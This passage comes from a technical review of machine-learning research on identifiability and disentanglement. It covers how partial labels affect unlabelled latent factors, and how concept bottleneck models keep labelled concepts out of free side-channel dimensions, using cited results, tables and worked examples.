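Recent identifiability results specify the assumptions needed for a definite answer. For training on labels alone, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a classifier with enough capacity, trained to the best possible loss, recovers, up to linear mixing, the latent factors that affect its labels. Dimensions that don't affect the classification loss "may be nonlinear or arbitrary". *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) reaches a similar linear guarantee by assuming that each class's latent factors cluster around a class vector.

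Linear guarantees help explain why simple probes often work, but they don't make individual dimensions readable. In the height example, every choice of k gives a linear mixture of a and b, so a guarantee up to linear mixing doesn't determine k. If the labels don't depend on beak shape, such a guarantee doesn't cover it at all.

The oldest additional assumption is that the factors are statistically independent. This is enough to separate linear mixtures under mild conditions, which exclude the normal variables in the rotation example. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) explains that with nonlinear mixing, many different sets of variables can be independent. The paper builds on a weaker guarantee, which applies when each factor's density jumps abruptly at values that don't depend on the other factors. These jumps form a grid aligned with the true factors. A model can recover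 which cell an example belongs to, up to the order and direction of the axes, but not its exact position in the cell.

Other assumptions concern how factors change the data instead of how often they occur together. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions and that every combination of their values is possible. Suppose the data in the height example are the two numbers a and b. Raising s by 1 moves the decoded output by (1, −k), and raising r by 1 moves it by (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular only when k = 0, so this assumption selects foot length, whereas an independence penalty selects something else. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also allows the true factors to differ from any statistically independent ones. But real factors may not have perpendicular effects. Wing colour and lighting,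 for example, both change the brightness of the same pixels, so their effects on a photograph are unlikely to be perpendicular.

Sparsity can also determine the remainder. If most concepts are absent from most images, their true values are usually zero. A remainder r = b + k·a is then zero whenever b is absent only if k = 0, because otherwise r is also nonzero when a is present without b. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) considers, among other settings, data in which each sample uses only some of the latent variables.

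According to the same paper, data from a second environment, such as a different hospital or camera, makes latent factors identifiable up to order and scale if the ratio of their variances in the two environments differs from factor to factor. For example, if two independent factors both have variance 1, their versions after the 45° rotation are uncorrelated, and the mixing can't be detected. If the first factor's variance is 4 in another environment and the second's is still 1, the rotated versions there have a covariance of 1.5, which shows that they are mixtures. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero.

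Data from several environments sometimes separate latent factors only into groups. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) combines such data with auxiliary labels. It can separate the factors that act the same way everywhere from those specific to one environment, provided that the two groups are uncorrelated. The shared factors are determined only up to an invertible transformation, so they may still be mixed together. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses differences between classes. It can identify the concepts of classes that differ enough, but concepts that similar classes share stay unidentifiable.

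Labels play only a small part in some of these guarantees. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, show that a small number of labelled examples can be enough to match learned variables to human concepts. Their theorem assumes that an earlier, unsupervised stage has already recovered every latent factor up to order and a separate transformation of each one. The labels are then used to identify which variable is which. The finite-sample guarantee also requires the correlation between any two variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07, far less than the 0.6 correlation between height and foot length. The method may still work when that condition is violated, and it also worked in experiments where the first stage had not fully separated the factors.

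*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that weak supervision often lets us identify much more general models. It also points to an unsolved problem for this whole line of work: what happens when none of the models under consideration matches the true distribution. That is surely the normal case for photographs of birds.

### Whether training finds a good remainder anyway

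One objection is that these theorems describe which solutions the loss permits, while real networks also have strong inductive biases. A generator that rotates the unlabelled factors by an angle that depends on the labelled one fits the data perfectly, but it is more complicated than necessary, and gradient descent may rarely find it.

Shu and colleagues have good evidence for this reply. They measured consistency and restrictiveness in 864 models trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of synthetic images of coloured objects in a room. Each model was supervised for only one of these properties, or for a single factor, yet the two properties were strongly correlated across models. The supervision can't explain this correlation, so they attribute it to inductive bias. They also think this bias misled earlier researchers into believing that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it.

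An important limit of this evidence is that the factors in Shapes3D vary independently. In such data, the remainder that is independent of s can also be the one that matches the human concept, so there is less pressure on the network to learn a different one. When factors are correlated, as height and foot length were, the independent remainder differs from the human concept. Even on Shapes3D, the preference is not fully reliable. Among models released by other researchers, Shu and colleagues found one with a dimension that consistently determined the object's colour but also changed other properties, such as its type.

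A preference for simple solutions can also lead a network to learn something other than the human concept. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd, without labels for the digits themselves. A network can solve this task by recognising each digit, but it only needs to know whether each is odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, they counted 64 unintended solutions when the rule for combining the digits was fixed in advance, and about 100,000 when the network also learned the rule.

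Six kinds of model had F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.99 on the task, but none scored above 0.49 on recognising the digits. Most merged different digits into the same concept. A penalty for poor reconstruction should discourage this, since an image of a 3 can't be rebuilt from knowing only that the digit is odd, but it did not improve the concepts in the tests. Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the same simplicity bias to keep free activations from duplicating a labelled concept, but here it discarded distinctions that a person would want to keep.

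Labelling every digit improved the concepts but still left part of the network undetermined. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. Its F1 score was 0.01 without digit labels and 0.40 with labels for all digits. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the output layer directly on the true digits and the correct answers.

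## Do labels on some factors help to separate the others?

Many arrangements of the unlabelled dimensions fit the same labels equally well, but training might still tend to produce one in which each unlabelled factor has its own dimension. Labels on wing colour might even make this more likely, since the unlabelled dimensions would no longer have to encode it. Only experiments in which some factors have no labels at all can test this. Most semi-supervised studies instead label every factor, but only on a few images. In the bird example, this would mean recording wing colour, beak shape, pose and lighting for 100 photographs, rather than wing colour alone.

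### What the scores measure

Researchers mostly test disentanglement on synthetic images because they can choose the value of every factor when generating the images. The dSprites dataset, for instance, has 737,280 small images of flat figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether one dimension stands out as the place where a factor is encoded. For K factors cₖ, it is

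MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(z₍₁₎; cₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; cₖ)] / H(cₖ)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two dimensions with the most information about cₖ. If a factor has five bits of uncertainty, and the best two dimensions carry four bits and one bit about it, its gap is 0.6. If they carry three bits each, the gap is zero.

To compute the FactorVAE score, the experimenter repeatedly holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and notes which latent dimension changes least. A majority vote then assigns each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension changed least. The score is the share of trials in which this assignment correctly identifies the fixed factor.

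Both scores average over all factors, so they can rise while the unlabelled factors stay mixed. Suppose each of the five dSprites factors has a gap of 0.1, and labels then raise the gap for shape to 0.9. The MIG increases from 0.10 to 0.26, although the other four gaps have not changed. If those four gaps had halved, the MIG would still have risen to 0.22.

### Every factor labelled on a few images

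In the largest study on using few labels, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 autoencoders on four datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (toys under different lighting and camera angles). They labelled either 100 images (0.01% to 0.5% of the total, depending on the dataset) or 1,000.

They compared two uses for the labels. One was to train 36 models without labels and then select the model with the best disentanglement score on the labelled images. The other was to add a supervised loss during training,

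L_concept = −Σ [cᵢ log σ(zᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ))]

where cᵢ is the value of factor i scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ squashes the latent value zᵢ into the same range. This ties each factor to its own dimension. In this second method, 90% of the labelled images went into training and the other 10% into choosing among 36 models.

With 100 fully labelled images, training on the labels gave the better result in 70.5% of comparisons, each on a randomly chosen dataset and score. It still did better in 64.8% of comparisons when the labels were limited to five values per factor, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random.

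Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, found that few labels were also enough for larger and more realistic images. StyleGAN is an image generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. On a synthetic dataset of a kitchen with a robot arm, labeling every factor on 0.25% of the images gave nearly the same disentanglement as labeling every factor on all of them. The same was true of labeling 2.5% of the images in a synthetic living-room dataset.

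Nie and colleagues' results also show why a model's score for predicting factors from images is a poor guide to how well it controls those factors in the images it generates. The labels train only the encoder, which predicts the factors from an image. A separate loss trains the generator to produce images from which the encoder can recover the requested factors. With labels on 0.1% of the kitchen images, the encoder's MIG was 0.812, and a similar score for control over the generated images was 0.965. When they removed the generator's separate loss, the encoder's score fell only to 0.719, but the control score dropped to 0.130.

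*An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2020) labelled every factor on 1% to 2.5% of images. Giving the decoder the true labels during training, much as the intervention loss inserts true concepts into a bottleneck, improved MIG in most comparisons. Adding five or more free dimensions also improved MIG, and scores stayed high with 50. But the labels covered every factor in the data, so the free dimensions had no unlabelled factors to separate.

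Both papers by Nie and co-authors leave partly labelled factors to future work.

### Two factors labelled, the rest unlabelled

Locatello and colleagues tested partial labels by labelling only two factors, drawn at random. With 100 labelled images, training on the labels lost its advantage over using them only for model selection, winning 50.0% of comparisons. With 1,000 labelled images, it won 62.6%.

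The result depends on the score used to select among the unsupervised models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which training on the labels did better, for four kinds of autoencoder. DCI disentanglement measures whether each dimension is important for predicting only one factor. SAP measures how much better the best single dimension predicts a factor than the second-best.

| Autoencoder | MIG, 100 labels | MIG, 1,000 | DCI, 100 | DCI, 1,000 | SAP, 100 | SAP, 1,000 |
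|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 34.1 | 47.2 | 45.6 | 56.0 | 62.7 | 65.6 |
| FactorVAE | 46.4 | 63.7 | 50.4 | 63.2 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| β-TCVAE | 37.0 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 75.8 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 48.4 | 61.6 | 41.4 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 72.8 |

With 100 labels, training on them won most comparisons only against models selected using SAP, which is unreliable with so few examples. Against models selected using MIG, it won clearly fewer than half the comparisons for two kinds of autoencoder. For the other two, its win rate was within one standard error (three to five percentage points) of 50%.

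We can't tell from these percentages whether labels help to separate the unlabelled factors. Both sides of each comparison use the same labels, so there is no baseline without them. The test scores also cover all the factors, including the two with labels. Cars3D has three factors, so only one was unlabelled. The improvement from 100 to 1,000 labels could therefore come entirely from the two labelled factors.

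Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to adapt the existing scores to a model meant to separate only some factors.

The selection results are more encouraging. On dSprites, the unsupervised models that scored well on two labelled factors also tended to score well on all five. Part of this correlation is automatic, since the two labelled factors count towards the full score. But if the rest is real, someone with labels for wing colour and beak shape could train many models without the labels, then use them to choose one that probably separates pose and lighting as well. The correlation was weaker than with coarse or noisy labels, and the researchers recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely.

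### Only shape labelled

Hajimiri, Lotfi and Soleymani Baghshah (2021) tested this more directly in *Semi-Supervised Disentanglement of Class-Related and Class-Independent Factors in VAE*. They trained an autoencoder on dSprites with labels for shape alone. Its latent space has a variable with one value for each of the three shapes, one dimension for variation specific to a shape, and five free dimensions for everything else. They ran each setting five times.

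| Images with a shape label | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 ± 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.626 ± 0.04 |
| 737 | 0.718 ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.735 ± 0.04 |
| 3,686 | 0.881 ± 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.905 ± 0.10 |

With 1,000 labels or fewer, the model did worse than with none. Hajimiri and colleagues explain that training repeats the few labelled images very often, so the model overfits to them. Siddharth and colleagues had earlier found that giving extra weight to scarce labelled images of digits improved classification up to a point, then caused overfitting.

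At first sight, the last two rows suggest that enough labels on shape improve the whole representation. A rough calculation shows why they needn't. If the test fixes each of the five factors equally often, the score is

score = 0.2a + 0.8b

where a is the accuracy on shape and b is the average accuracy on the other four. Hajimiri and colleagues report that the unsupervised model did not capture shape in a disentangled way. If a was therefore close to zero, a score of 0.775 means that b was already about 0.97, and labels could hardly have improved the other factors. With 10,000 labels, the score of 0.905 fits any b between 0.88 and 1, depending on how well the model recognised shape. The unlabelled factors might have become slightly better separated, or noticeably worse.

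The drop with 100 labels is more informative. The score of 0.626 means b was at most 0.78, even if the model got no credit for shape. The model had little accuracy on shape to lose, so the labels almost certainly made the other four factors harder to tell apart.

This holds only if a was close to zero without labels. A dimension that mixes shape with size can sometimes count toward the score for shape, in which case b started lower and had more room to improve. Reporting the accuracy for each factor would have settled this. The large spread in the last two rows also suggests that the labels worked much better in some runs than in others. With 3,686 labels, removing a penalty that keeps the three shapes apart in the latent space lowered the score from 0.881 to 0.829, a drop well within that spread.

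In the same paper's figures, unlabelled factors do have their own dimensions. On handwritten digits, with 256 images labelled by digit, changing one free dimension altered the slant and another the thickness. On photographs of celebrities, with 0.5% of images labelled for attributes such as hair colour and glasses, free dimensions controlled the direction of the face, background colour and hair length.

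The labels probably did not cause this. Siddharth and colleagues also labelled only the digit, and expected the style variables to stay entangled. The rest of the training objective is a more likely cause. Hajimiri and colleagues limit how much information the free dimensions can carry and raise the limit gradually, a technique that other researchers developed for separating factors without labels. Training the same model without labels and comparing the results would show whether the labels contributed anything, but the paper does not do this for the digits or faces.

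### Free dimensions without a score of their own

Other experiments with partial labels mainly evaluate the labelled part of the representation. Siddharth and colleagues repeated their digit experiment on photographs of house numbers, with labels on 1,000 of 70,000 images and 15 free dimensions for style. They measured the model's error rate on the digit but showed the style only in generated pictures. On faces, they measured errors in identity and lighting direction, both of which had labels.

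Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021), in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, address the case where only some factors are labelled, because nobody can list every factor in a real photograph. Their model has a classifier for each labelled attribute and puts everything else into a residual code. On Shapes3D, they labelled the colours of the floor, wall and object, but not size, shape or viewing angle. On dSprites, they labelled size and position, but not rotation or shape.

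With 1,000 labels per attribute, the method of Gabbay and colleagues reached a MIG of 1.00 on Shapes3D and 0.57 on dSprites, compared with 0.08 and 0.01 for the semi-supervised method of Locatello and colleagues. These scores cover only the labelled attributes. They also understate the older method's performance, because Gabbay and colleagues scrambled the order of the label values when they ran it. They did this because many real attributes, such as an animal's species, have no natural order. But size and position do have one, and the older method relies on it. In the original study of that method, training on 100 scrambled labels beat selecting models by MIG with correct labels in only 31% to 40% of comparisons.

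Gabbay and colleagues aim only to represent the unlabelled attributes in a single code whose dimensions "may remain entangled". The appendix to *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* explains that the usual disentanglement scores therefore don't apply to this code, so it uses linear probes instead. These probes can't show whether an attribute such as shape has its own dimension.

The appendix also reports a test on real faces, called attribute dependency. It changes one attribute, such as gender, and uses 40 classifiers to measure how much other attributes change with it. This is close to what someone steering a model wants to know, but a low score can be misleading. One competing method had the lowest dependency for gender, 0.36, because it barely changed gender. The method of Gabbay and colleagues scored 0.44 with a larger change, and StyleCLIP, which edits images from text descriptions,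 scored 0.78 with the largest. Even a reliable score would measure how changing a labelled attribute affects the others, not whether pose and lighting are separate from each other.

In *Supervising Variational Autoencoder Latent Representations with Language*, Lu, Marathe and Martin (2023) labelled only colour, using text descriptions with 954 colour names, and left shape, size, rotation, skew, hatching and shadow unlabelled. They measured how closely a recoloured image matched the requested colour and how well it kept its structure. Larger latent vectors tended to preserve structure better but match colour worse, whereas extra dimensions only helped in the autoencoder study where every factor had labels. The structure scores assess the image as a whole, so a model could score well even if its latent dimensions thoroughly mixed rotation and hatching.

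Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to score the unlabelled factors separately either. Almudévar and colleagues came close in 2025 by withholding the labels of some properties, but measured how much information about those properties remained, not how it was arranged.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for video and other sequences, uses labels after training to find which group of latent dimensions corresponds to each factor, without assuming that every factor fits in one dimension. One version trains a classifier for each factor and checks which dimensions the classifier relies on most. The benchmark applies this procedure to unsupervised models, but an experimenter could use it on a model trained with shape labels only, keeping the labels for the other factors for the test. Comparing the results for those factors with results from the same model trained without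 labels would show whether the shape labels helped to separate them.

### When the factors are correlated

The standard synthetic datasets contain every combination of factors equally often, which is rarely true of real photographs. Träuble and colleagues measured how much this matters by training 4,260 models, most of them on data in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. The pairs included object size and viewing angle, object colour and size, and rotation and horizontal position. They drew each pair of values with probability

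p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α matches the ranges of the two factors and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At their strongest setting, σ was 0.2 of the range, so a medium-sized object usually appeared at an angle near the middle of its range. All other factors varied independently.

Six kinds of unsupervised autoencoder, most of which encourage independent dimensions, failed to reliably separate the two correlated factors, as expected from the example of height and foot length. The models could still represent combinations of the factors that were missing from the training data, such as a small object at an unusual angle, so an inability to represent those combinations did not cause the mixing.

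These models were trained without labels, so the experiment does not show what partial labels would have done. But labels on a third factor that is independent of size and angle, such as floor colour, contain no information about how to separate the two. Such labels could help only indirectly, through the shared weights. The partial-label experiments on dSprites and Shapes3D did not test this harder case.

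Träuble and colleagues report two remedies that worked. One was to correct the trained model with a few labels, collected afterwards to resolve the correlation. In the height example, these labels would be measurements of foot length.

The other was to train on pairs of images that differ in only some factors, such as neighbouring frames of a video. The method estimates which latent dimensions should be the same for both images and averages each of those dimensions across the pair. Nobody has to name the factors or say which changed. If an object turns between two frames while its size stays the same, the pair provides evidence that angle and size are separate, even if they are strongly correlated in the dataset as a whole.

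## Does a labelled concept stay out of the unlabelled dimensions?

Labels on wing colour give a network one dimension that stands for wing colour, but they don't stop the free dimensions from encoding it too. If they do, the species output can use the free dimensions instead, and an expert who corrects the wing score may not change the predicted species. This can happen even when the wing score encodes only wing colour, whereas the problem in leaky bottlenecks was that the score contained extra information.

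The joint loss L_main + λ · L_concept does not penalize a copy of the labelled concept in the unlabelled dimensions, because a linear output layer can produce the same output in many ways. Suppose that the wing score s and one free activation both equal 1 for black wings and 0 otherwise, and that black wings should add 6 to the total for "crow". The weights on s and the free activation could then be 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 0 and 6. All three pairs give the same loss, but raising s from 0 to 1 by hand adds 6, 3 or 0 to the total, respectively.

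Ordinary training can even favour sharing. Weight decay, a common technique, penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 36 for the first and last choices and 18 for the middle one. With nine copies in r, the penalty is lowest when all ten weights are 0.6, so a correction has a tenth of its proper effect. A larger λ doesn't prevent this, because λ multiplies a term that doesn't contain r.

### Finding a copy and testing whether the output uses it

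A probe on r can find a copy, but its accuracy needs a baseline, because correlated concepts predict one another. Foot length alone, for example, predicted height with an R² of 0.36. The excess over what correlation explains is

I(R; C) − I(U; C)

where C is the labelled concept and U stands for the true values of the unlabelled concepts that r is supposed to encode. Estimating it requires test labels for U. The shared species labels of the bird photographs add a complication, because any remainder that identifies the species also determines the wing-colour label.

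Zabounidis and colleagues run three interventions to test whether the output uses the copy. They replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, replace them with those of another image chosen at random, or keep them and insert a random remainder. If the labelled concepts contain everything needed for the task and the output relies on them, random concepts should reduce accuracy to about chance, and a random remainder should make little difference.

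The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) of Debot and Marra instead compares a model's normal predictions with those it makes when r no longer depends on the input. For this second mode, they replace r with an average over the training data or with a constant learned in training. The score is the share of n test inputs on which the two predictions agree:

SIS = (1/n) · Σ 1[ŷ(s, r) = ŷ(s, r̄)]

Here r̄ is the replacement, and the bracket is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 test images has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

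A low SIS doesn't prove that r contains a copy of the labelled concept. In the CIFAR-100 example, the concept narrows an image down to five classes, and r has to supply the information that distinguishes them. Without r, even an ideal model would match its normal predictions only about one time in five. A high SIS can also mislead when one answer is common. If a model normally classifies 80% of faces as young, and classifies every face as young once r is cut off, its SIS is 80% even though the concepts contributed nothing.

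Measures of information can miss the problem. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score estimates how much of the predictive information the concepts contain. Debot and Marra describe a model whose linear output layer puts all its weight on one unlabelled activation, which is computed from information in the concepts. The model's completeness score is perfect, but changing a labelled concept's score has no effect on the output.

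### A side channel in use when the concepts suffice

In Debot and Marra's XOR example, the target is true when exactly one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present. A linear output layer cannot compute this from c₁ and c₂ alone, so it must also use r. If one activation in r encodes "c₁ and not c₂" and another encodes "c₂ and not c₁", the layer can compute the target by adding them. Everything in r is then a function of the labelled concepts.

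If the four combinations of c₁ and c₂ are equally common, a linear rule on the concepts alone can be right for at most three of them, so an accurate model of this kind can't have an SIS above 75%. Making r independent of the concepts would remove the useful combinations from it and reduce accuracy to 75% as well. A more flexible output layer would solve the task from the concepts alone, but a person could no longer tell from a list of weights how it reaches its predictions.

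Debot and Marra discourage use of the side channel by penalizing the difference between the two modes' predicted probabilities. They tested this penalty on photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are incomplete, and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task is to predict the sum and the labels identify both digits. They plot SIS against accuracy but do not list scores before and after adding the penalty. In the plots, models trained only for accuracy have low SIS, and the penalty raises it substantially.

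On the digit sums, models with a neural network as the output layer used the side channel even though they didn't need it. With the penalty, they stopped using it and kept high accuracy. Models with a linear output layer could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A model that applies logical rules to the concepts did nearly perfectly on both measures once its rules came from a decision tree.

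On the faces, the most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting whether a face was young belonged to free activations. With it, the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. The penalised models were also more responsive to corrections. The comparison of SIS values somewhat favours them, though, because they learn their replacement for r during training, while the other models receive an average of their training vectors, which their output layer may never have received before.

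Debot and Marra argue that separating r from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for an answer to be based on the concepts. Even if r contains only beak shape, it could determine most answers, and a perfect copy of wing colour in r does no harm if the output never uses it. However, penalising all use of r also discourages the network from using beak shape, even though the side channel was added for that purpose.

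### Adding free concepts without a penalty

Some designs add unlabelled dimensions and rely on training to keep them distinct. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) combined the 112 bird attributes with 144 unlabelled concepts in their CBM-AUC model. Species error fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, and with only 16 unlabelled concepts it fell to 18.3%. The scores for the labelled attributes also became slightly more accurate.

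The evidence about overlap is indirect. The researchers gradually removed labels, adding a free unit for each one removed, and measured how strongly each attribute correlated with its best-matching unit. The correlation fell about as fast as in an ordinary bottleneck, so single free units apparently didn't encode the attributes that had lost their labels. This doesn't test whether free units copy attributes that still have labels. The measure would also miss a copy spread over several units, because each unit would correlate only weakly with the attribute.

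In CBM-AUC, information can bypass the labelled scores in a second way, through the weights in the output. The output is Σ θᵢ(x) · cᵢ(x), and another part of the network computes the weights θᵢ from the photograph. If "black wings" is 1 for both a crow and a blackbird, its weight can still be 5 for one and −5 for the other, so the weight can convey the beak shape. Debot and Marra therefore count these weights as part of the side channel.

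The unlabelled concepts weren't easy to interpret either. In a second experiment, on driving scenes, one of them responded to a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead at once. Sawada and Nakamura describe such concepts as entangled and leave separating them as an open problem.

### Penalties on overlap

Zabounidis and colleagues compared the covariance penalty, whitening and the mutual-information penalty in the same networks. During training, they gave the output layer the true concepts and blocked the species loss from changing the predicted ones. The species loss therefore could not add extra information to s, but r could still duplicate the concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

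| Data | Treatment of r | No intervention | True concepts | Random concepts | Random r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | No r | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | No penalty | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| | Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | Mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| CIFAR-100 | No r | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | No penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
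| | Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

Without a penalty, the bird model's predictions depended little on its concepts. Replacing a bird's attributes with those of a random other bird reduced accuracy only from 79% to 75%, although the 112 attributes alone are enough to identify the species. Yet supplying the true concepts raised accuracy to 93%, so a test with correct values would have suggested that the model used its concepts well. Probably r determined most predictions by itself, and the concepts decided the prediction for birds that r left uncertain. The hybrid with 500 free activations also became more accurate when Espinosa Zarlenga inserted correct values, but for the same reason this may not show that it used its concepts well.

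The mutual-information penalty had by far the largest effect on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its results are close to those expected if the remainder is independent of the group. Such a remainder could, for example, number the five classes within each group from 1 to 5. With random concepts, accuracy should then be near 5%, because a random image comes from the right group about one time in 20. It was 8%. With a random remainder, accuracy was 11%, the same as for a bottleneck with no remainder.

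This kind of numbering would be hard for a person to use because the loss doesn't align the numbers across groups. The value 3 might mean one species among the fish and an unrelated one among the flowers. The remainder would be free of the labelled concept but impossible to interpret without it, as in Verghese and colleagues' counterexample, where the remainder recorded only whether two answers matched.

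Whitening and the covariance penalty remove only linear overlap, which can leave a complete copy. Suppose a single free activation has these values for the four example species:

| Species | Black wings | Stout beak | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | yes | 2 |
| Blackbird | yes | no | −2 |
| Cardinal | no | yes | 1 |
| Robin | no | no | −1 |

The average of r is zero for both black-winged birds and the others, so r has no covariance with wing colour. But its sign gives the beak shape and its size gives the wing colour. Even a linear output layer can use this to identify the species. If it gives each species the total m·r − m²/2, where m is that species' value of r, the correct species always gets the highest total. The wing score is then redundant, and neither linear remedy would remove anything.

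The covariance penalty may be weak for a simpler reason. Zabounidis and colleagues' formula sums only the off-diagonal entries of the matrix comparing concepts with free dimensions. Taken literally, it doesn't penalise the third free dimension, for example, for copying the third concept. If their code follows the formula, including the diagonal entries might make the penalty work better.

Linear remedies can still be useful. On the knee x-rays, replacing the concepts with random values reduced accuracy to 67% with no penalty, 56% with the covariance penalty and 38% with whitening, compared with 39% for a bottleneck without r. Whitening did as well here as the mutual-information penalty, which reduced accuracy to 40%. But randomizing r reduced the whitened model's accuracy from 71% to 56%, so its output still depended on r. With the mutual-information penalty, randomizing r hardly changed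 accuracy (67% to 66%).

Estimated mutual information also usually predicted a model's accuracy with true concepts better than correlation did, at least for larger remainders. With eight free dimensions on CIFAR-100, it accounted for 88% of the variation in that accuracy between models, while correlation accounted for 13%. On the birds, correlation was the better predictor for most of the smaller remainders.

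Enforcing independence has drawbacks even when mutual information is estimated well. The mutual-information penalty lowered normal accuracy from 79% to 76% on the birds and from 72% to 67% on the x-rays. When Zabounidis and colleagues used the original, noisier bird labels, the penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%, and the model still reached 54% with random concepts. They suggest that with these labels the penalty does only harm, because it forces the output to use unreliable concepts. When concepts are correlated, an unlabelled remainder that is independent of the labelled concepts can't match the human concept it should represent.

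### Training against a classifier

Another way to remove a concept from r is to train a classifier to detect it in r while training r to make the classifier fail. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) explains that the classifier's loss is a proxy for mutual information. Ideally, r becomes independent of the concept, and the classifier does no better than chance. The paper also warns that training against a classifier is difficult because gradients can vanish or become unstable.

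In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied this to the language model Llama 3 8B. They placed a layer of labelled neurons beside a layer of free ones, and a final linear layer predicted the next word from both. The labels were the classes of four text datasets, such as sport or business for news articles. A linear classifier learned to predict the class from the free neurons, while the free neurons learned to make the classifier's predictions uniform across the classes.

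To test steering, the researchers set the target neuron to 100 and the other labelled neurons to 0, generated texts without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check each text's class. The table gives the percentage of texts that it assigned to the target class.

| Text | Classes | Chance | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50 | 69 | 95 |
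| News | 4 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 7 | 21 | 76 |

Sun and colleagues describe the results without the adversary as close to random generation. This is roughly true of the film reviews, but the news and encyclopedia results are two to three times the rate expected by chance, so the free neurons weakened the labelled ones without making them useless.

The accuracy of the labelled neurons did not reveal this. On the encyclopedia topics, they identified the class of a text 99.3% of the time without the adversary and 99.2% with it, while steering success rose from 21% to 76%. The adversary reduced fluency slightly on three datasets, but on the film reviews, perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to another language model) rose from 59 to 116.

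Because the classifier is linear, this method misses the same kinds of dependence as the covariance penalty. Given the r of the four species above, a linear classifier trained with the usual loss would assign black wings a probability of 50% for every bird, so r would already meet the training goal. More generally, such a classifier can't do better than guessing if and only if the average of r is the same for every class, which is also when r has zero covariance with the class labels. A non-linear classifier could detect dependence that a linear one misses, though it would probably make training harder.

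The steering results show that the labelled neurons gained influence, but the free neurons may still encode the concepts. Setting a labelled neuron to 100 might overpower a copy of its concept in the free neurons. One could test for such a copy by freezing the network and training a new, more flexible classifier on the free neurons.

### Switching off the side channel during training

Dropout is simpler, because it needs no measure of overlap. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, present CREAM, a bottleneck in which designers specify which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each class. It has an optional side channel with one value per class. During training, they set the whole channel to zero with probability p, so the expected main loss is

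p · L_main(s, 0) + (1 − p) · L_main(s, r)

In the example where black wings should add 6 to the total for "crow", let w_s be the weight on the wing score, w_r the weight on its copy in r, and p the probability that dropout removes r. With squared error, the loss for a black-winged bird is p(w_s − 6)² + (1 − p)(w_s + w_r − 6)². For any p between 0 and 1, the loss is zero only when w_s is 6 and w_r is 0. The copy can stay in r, but the output no longer uses it. Using beak shape, however, lowers the second term without raising the first. Dropout therefore discourages duplication more than it discourages supplying missing information.

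Real wing scores contain mistakes, so r can still lower the loss by correcting them, and the dropout rate matters in practice. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the balance by Concept Channel Importance,

CCI = φ_s / (φ_s + φ_r)

where φ_s and φ_r are the average contributions of the concepts and the side channel to predictive performance. For two channels, the average runs over what a channel adds by itself and what it adds to the other one. The researchers recommend keeping CCI above 0.5 and found that p of about 0.8 was a good default. With almost no dropout, models fell below that threshold. But two channels that could replace each other completely would each get half the credit, so a CCI slightly above 0.5 doesn't rule out an almost complete copy.

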